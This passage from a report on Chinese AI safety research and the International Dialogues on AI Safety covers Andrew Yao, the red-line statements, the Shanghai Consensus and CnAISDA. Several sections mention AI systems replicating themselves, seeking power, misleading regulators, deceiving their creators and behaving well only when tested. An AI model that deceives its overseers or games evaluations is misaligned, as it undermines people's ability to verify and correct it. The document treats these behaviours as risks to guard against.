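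*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a newer test, suggests caution about generalising. It tested eight leading models on expert-written scenarios about crisis escalation, arms control, proliferation and non-proliferation. The models almost never used nuclear weapons but threatened to use them far more often. Their answers often varied from run to run, and a model's behaviour in a crisis was often a poor guide to its behaviour in the other three areas. The country a model represented made more difference than sentences urging it to strike.

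The two studies used different models and tasks, so the later result doesn't refute the earlier one. But it does mean that a model's rate of nuclear launches in one simulation can't be assumed to be a fixed property of the model.

### Outside assessments

Surveys of Chinese AI safety research from 2024 leave out the institute. In May 2024, Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, published *The State of AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI collected papers since April 2023 on the safety of the most advanced models and looked at the last two or three authors on each, who usually guide the research. It counted a group as key if at least one of its researchers was among these last authors on three or more papers.

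Eleven groups qualified. The report's text names ten of them, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and teams at Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, but not the institute. Wu is the last author of the DPO study, which came out within the period, but one such paper would not have been enough for the institute to qualify. The method may also undercount the institute, because a professor with posts at both the institute and a university is likely to be listed under the university.

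The ranking predates *Nuclear Deployed*, and Concordia AI released a new edition in July 2026. Still, Chinese researchers were already publishing nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of advanced models in the six months before the 2024 report. Even if the institute's scientists wrote several more papers than the two described here, their work would be a small part of the total.

Later in 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked at which Chinese bodies did work similar to that of the AI safety institutes of the United States and Britain. Its *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* recommends five, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua's I-AIIG. The full version, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, also summarises every other candidate the researchers identified, and the Qi Zhi Institute is not among them.

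To qualify, a body needed close government links and had to do safety research, set standards or promote cooperation. If such work was not its main activity, it needed more than one sign of involvement, such as several publications. The institute has the city's support, so its absence seems more likely to be due to a shortage of visible safety work by 2024.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is much more like a foreign safety institute, has produced far more. By late 2024 it had built SALAD-Bench, which tests models for dangers such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation, and FLAMES, which tests whether models follow both general principles of harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. It also runs OpenCompass, a widely used model evaluation platform that includes some safety tests. In 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*,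 the laboratory published its own strategy for reducing the risks of advanced AI, along with the results of its risk evaluations.

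## Andrew Yao's warnings and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Safety research is a small part of the institute's work, but its director, Andrew Yao, has put his name to some of the bluntest warnings about AI signed by Chinese scientists. He is one of four founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that each end with a signed statement. The institute co-hosted the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025. It also helped found the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that acts as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

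### Yao's argument

Yao told Jin (2025), in the interview *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design, his own field. A theorist who designs an algorithm can often prove that it gives the right answer for every input. Nobody can prove anything comparable about a large neural network, so its developers have to rely on tests, which cover only a fraction of the situations it will encounter. Yao also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) is arriving faster than expected, and he pointed to other experts' argument that people may be unable to control systems smarter than themselves.

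Yao's list of risks has changed over time. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he spoke of threats to data and network security, of social upheaval such as mass unemployment, and of a threat to human survival. At the 2025 conference, as Zhang (2025) reported, he warned of a widening digital divide if a few countries or companies control AI. In July 2026 he named misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). The account doesn't define the last two, which presumably refer to agents that work unsupervised for long periods and to people who stop thinking for themselves because they rely on machines. To address these risks, he proposed open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce.

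Yao does not oppose AI. On the morning of the same day, he had told another audience that AI would be very different in five years and that the key question was how people and AI tools could form better teams. *知名院士，发出警醒* (王, 2026) reports his view that even MIT and Tsinghua will stay at the forefront only if their staff and students adapt quickly.

The most detailed demands to carry his name are in "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress", the paper that he and 24 co-authors published in *Science* in May 2024. They argued that companies were racing to build systems that act on their own, while research on controlling such systems and rules for governing them lagged behind. They asked for the following:

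- Companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Governments should require developers to register their most advanced systems and report incidents, should protect whistleblowers, and should give outside auditors deep access to the models.
- Developers should have to show that a system is safe, as they do in aviation or medicine, instead of leaving regulators to show that it is dangerous.
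- Governments should write rules in advance that take effect when AI reaches a given capability. For the most capable systems, they should be ready to license development, limit what the systems may do on their own, or halt work altogether.

Joseph Sifakis, who won the 2007 Turing Award for work on automatically checking that systems meet their specifications, rejects the idea of slowing down. In October 2026 he told 吴 (2026), in *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强，AI闯祸必须对开发者追责*, that the real problem is who is responsible for harm. He said developers can't escape liability by claiming that a system was too clever or unpredictable. He also suspected companies that show off their agents' hacking skills of pressuring governments and the public, which he called a kind of blackmail.

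Sifakis was not replying to Yao, and their positions overlap. He too wants independent regulators, and he thinks that nobody should use an unsafe system. But liability mostly takes effect after the harm, and a large enough disaster would cause more damage than any company could pay for. That is a reason to also want the power to halt development, for which Sifakis's approach has no obvious substitute.

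### How a dialogue works

Yao co-convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, has run the later meetings with different local partners.

| Meeting | Date | Hosts and partners |
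|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

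The Beijing meeting followed the usual pattern. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists spent the first day discussing their research plans and possible forms of regulation, and agreed on a statement by the end of it. On the second day they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI, which was not a neutral observer, reports that the officials were enthusiastic but doesn't name them.

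The organisers' accounts don't explain who writes the first draft or how the group settles disagreements. Participants don't have to sign. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai dialogue but is not among the signatories IDAIS lists.

Signatories also choose which of their posts to give. The list that accompanied the first statement gave Yao's posts at Tsinghua and the Chinese University of Hong Kong but not his post at the institute. IDAIS now lists his institute post first, even for that meeting.

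### From Oxford to Venice

Nineteen people signed the first statement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints in full. They wrote that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades". They asked governments to register models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres and to require independent audits. They also wanted "red lines" that, if crossed, would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, but didn't specify any. They demanded that developers spend a third of their research money on safety, as the *Science* paper did seven months later.

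The Beijing signatories filled the gap. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they drew five such lines. An AI system must not:

- have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree and take part,
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly,
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions,
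- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm,
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The fifth line protects the other four, because a regulator can't enforce a limit if a system can hide how close it is. Three of the five forbid an ability as well as an act, which is a much stricter standard. A model able to carry out an attack would be over the line even if it had never attacked anything, and a developer can't establish what a model is unable to do just by watching it behave. The signatories therefore put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to offer rigorous tests, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". To enforce the lines, they suggested giving a country access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules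 met a common standard.

The Venice meeting dealt with how to carry this out. The signatories, who included Yao and He Tianxing, declared AI safety a "global public good" and asked states to keep cooperation on it separate from their wider rivalry. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals. National safety authorities would agree on emergency plans and incident reporting. Developers would have to give safety assurances before releasing powerful models. International funds would pay for research into verification, so that states could check each other's claims about their AI, for example through special features on AI chips.

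Under the proposed safety assurances, experts would first set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to write a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. A state could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. Monitoring would continue after release. Since nobody yet knew how to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced system, the proposal, read strictly, could have stopped such systems entirely.

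Futurism wrote that the Venice statement was strong on remedies but rather vague about what the risks were and how they would arise. The criticism is fair if the statement is read alone, although the signatories referred readers to the Beijing red lines.

### Shanghai, July 2025

The institute was a host of the fourth dialogue. According to its home page (上海期智研究院), Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, visited at Yao's invitation. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the visit as apparently Hinton's first trip to China. If so, he must have joined the Beijing dialogue remotely.

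Yao and two of the institute's principal investigators, Xu Wei and He Tianxing, signed what became known as the Shanghai Consensus. IDAIS lists 32 signatories, including a researcher at Anthropic, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun, the former diplomat Fu Ying, and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The last two may matter more than the famous signatories because CAICT, a state think tank, helps write China's AI standards.

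Earlier statements had treated loss of control mainly as a future problem, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some current systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They cited examples and case studies of models that deceive. Xu Wei also had evidence from his group's study of simulated catastrophes, published the same month. Such tests are enough to support the signatories' statement, because they claimed only that the behaviour exists, not that it is common.

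The consensus has three demands:

1. Developers of the most advanced models should have to give safety assurances, through rigorous evaluation, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after release.
2. Countries should agree on red lines for AI behaviour that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.
3. Governments and developers should invest in "safe-by-design" AI, meaning systems built to be safe from the start instead of corrected afterwards.

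Deception makes the first demand harder to satisfy. If a model can recognise a test and behave well during it, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave later. Monitoring after release helps, but it may catch a problem too late. The third demand, which comes closest to the guarantees Yao says are missing, would in principle solve this problem, but it is also the furthest from being put into practice.

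Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the consensus, noted that much of it repeated earlier statements and that the new element was its urgency. Jin wrongly described it as the first global call to keep AI under human control; the Oxford signatories had asked for sufficient human control in 2023.

After the discussions, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. On 24 July, Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and one of the Politburo's 24 members, received Hinton, Yao, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development, but quotes no discussion of particular dangers. Hinton later met a vice minister of science and technology and told him that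 AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI notes that the official summaries of both meetings don't reveal which safety risks came up.

Yao told Jin that Shanghai could attract experts from abroad and become one of the world's main centres for AI safety governance. Such an event gives the city prestige at little cost and lets the institute serve its sponsor in a way unrelated to robots or chips.

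### London, April 2026

The fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society, and the institute was not among its hosts. Yao again signed the statement, which this time focused on how people might misuse AI rather than on what AI might do by itself. The English text in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) forecasts that within a year (by April 2027), non-state groups with minimal capacity will gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have had.

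The signatories reasoned that AI lowers the skill needed to cause harm and increases the harm a skilled attacker can do. They said leading systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. If so, AI had come close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks within about two years, and no shutdown had followed.

Their demands were therefore more practical. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write them into a legal compact, not only into voluntary promises. They also wanted trusted defenders to get new models early enough to fix weaknesses before attackers found them. In the long run, they wanted critical software rebuilt with the help of methods such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it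 should.

The signatories' second concern was biology, on a slower timetable. They asked for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and for limits on who can use the most dangerous biological capabilities. Developers can't recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, so the signatories recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, while admitting that this would only delay the danger. The advice directly affects Chinese developers, since many of them publish their models' weights.

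The Shanghai Consensus centred on loss of control, but the London Declaration mentions it mainly as one of the later risks that cyberattacks should warn of. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) identifies Yao only by his Tsinghua titles. A month before the London meeting, the head of the Safe AI Forum took a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI to discuss safety with Yao.

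### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The dialogues bring together individuals, whereas CnAISDA's members are institutions. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute is one of its founders, along with Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI, CAICT and others. CnAISDA first appeared in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to *“人工智能技术及其应用进展”专题边会在巴黎举行*, on the news site 光明网, the institute and Tsinghua's I-AIIG organised CnAISDA's side event there on 11 February. The theme was progress in AI technology and its applications, which is not obviously a safety topic. CnAISDA's Chinese name also puts development before safety and calls it a research network.

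In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) considered the safety institute's creation a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in China. But they judged that the safety institute served mainly to represent China abroad and that its tie to the government was unclear.

At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre of China's main economic planning agency, said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI called this the first public confirmation by an official. His statement makes clear that the government approves of the association, but not who pays for it or whether regulators have to listen to it.

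Huo spoke at a three-hour session that CnAISDA organised, the conference's first plenary devoted explicitly to safety. CAICT released a new version there of the voluntary safety commitments that Chinese companies first made in December 2024. Five more companies joined the original 17, and all of them promised to take part in international exchanges on safety. But the new version dropped an earlier mention of agents and embodied AI, and the companies' descriptions of how they carry out the commitments remained generic.

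CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting on 18 July 2026, where Yao set out his latest list of risks. More than 70 people attended, including visitors from Britain, the United States and India and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao opened the meeting by describing a Tsinghua team's work on automated safety tests, and Xu Wei spoke on safety benchmarks. The co-hosts included three Tsinghua bodies but not the Shanghai institute, and both men appeared under their Tsinghua titles. The institute's part in the association was most visible at the Paris event. Since then, at least in public, Tsinghua has taken on much of the work.

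### Effects on policy

China's leaders now speak about loss of control in terms close to those of the dialogues. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and asked for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Venice signatories had proposed early-warning thresholds and emergency plans two years earlier. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's speech in a deliberately one-sided collection of statements. MIRI, a research institute known for its fears about AI, compiled the collection to show that China is willing to cooperate.

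Similar language doesn't prove influence, and Xi has other sources of advice. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, he warned publicly that humans could become unable to predict or control AI that runs its own training. Zheng did not sign any of the first four statements.

The influence of the red lines idea is easier to trace. In an article on behaviour that AI systems must never show, the World Economic Forum (2025) pointed to the Beijing statement as an earlier treatment of the concept, although such references do not bind anyone.

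Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues with the Cold War scientific meetings that earned a Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Its author co-founded the Berggruen Institute, a host of the Venice meeting. The comparison is reasonable as far as method goes, since scientists in both cases keep talking when their governments don't and have proposals ready when official talks resume. Official talks may now be resuming. According to *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (肖, 2026), Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks between their governments on AI, the first since May 2024. A month earlier, the London signatories had said that the United States and China had a particular duty to coordinate. No public evidence links their statement to the agreement, and the incidents and new capabilities of the past year would have given both governments enough reason to talk.

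Governments have been quicker to build institutions for spreading AI than for restraining it. ICT4Peace (2026) reports that 29 states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a year after China proposed it. The organization might one day do what the Shanghai signatories wanted from an international body, but China's accompanying promises include regional centres abroad and five thousand training places for developing countries, not checks on red lines. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* found a similar gap in consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before a 2026 international meeting on AI governance. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

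The first dialogue asked for a third of research spending to go to AI safety. Almost three years later, in September 2026, Zhang Hongjiang, who signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, told Yicai Global that the world's investment in keeping AI under control was far from adequate (*Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, 2026).
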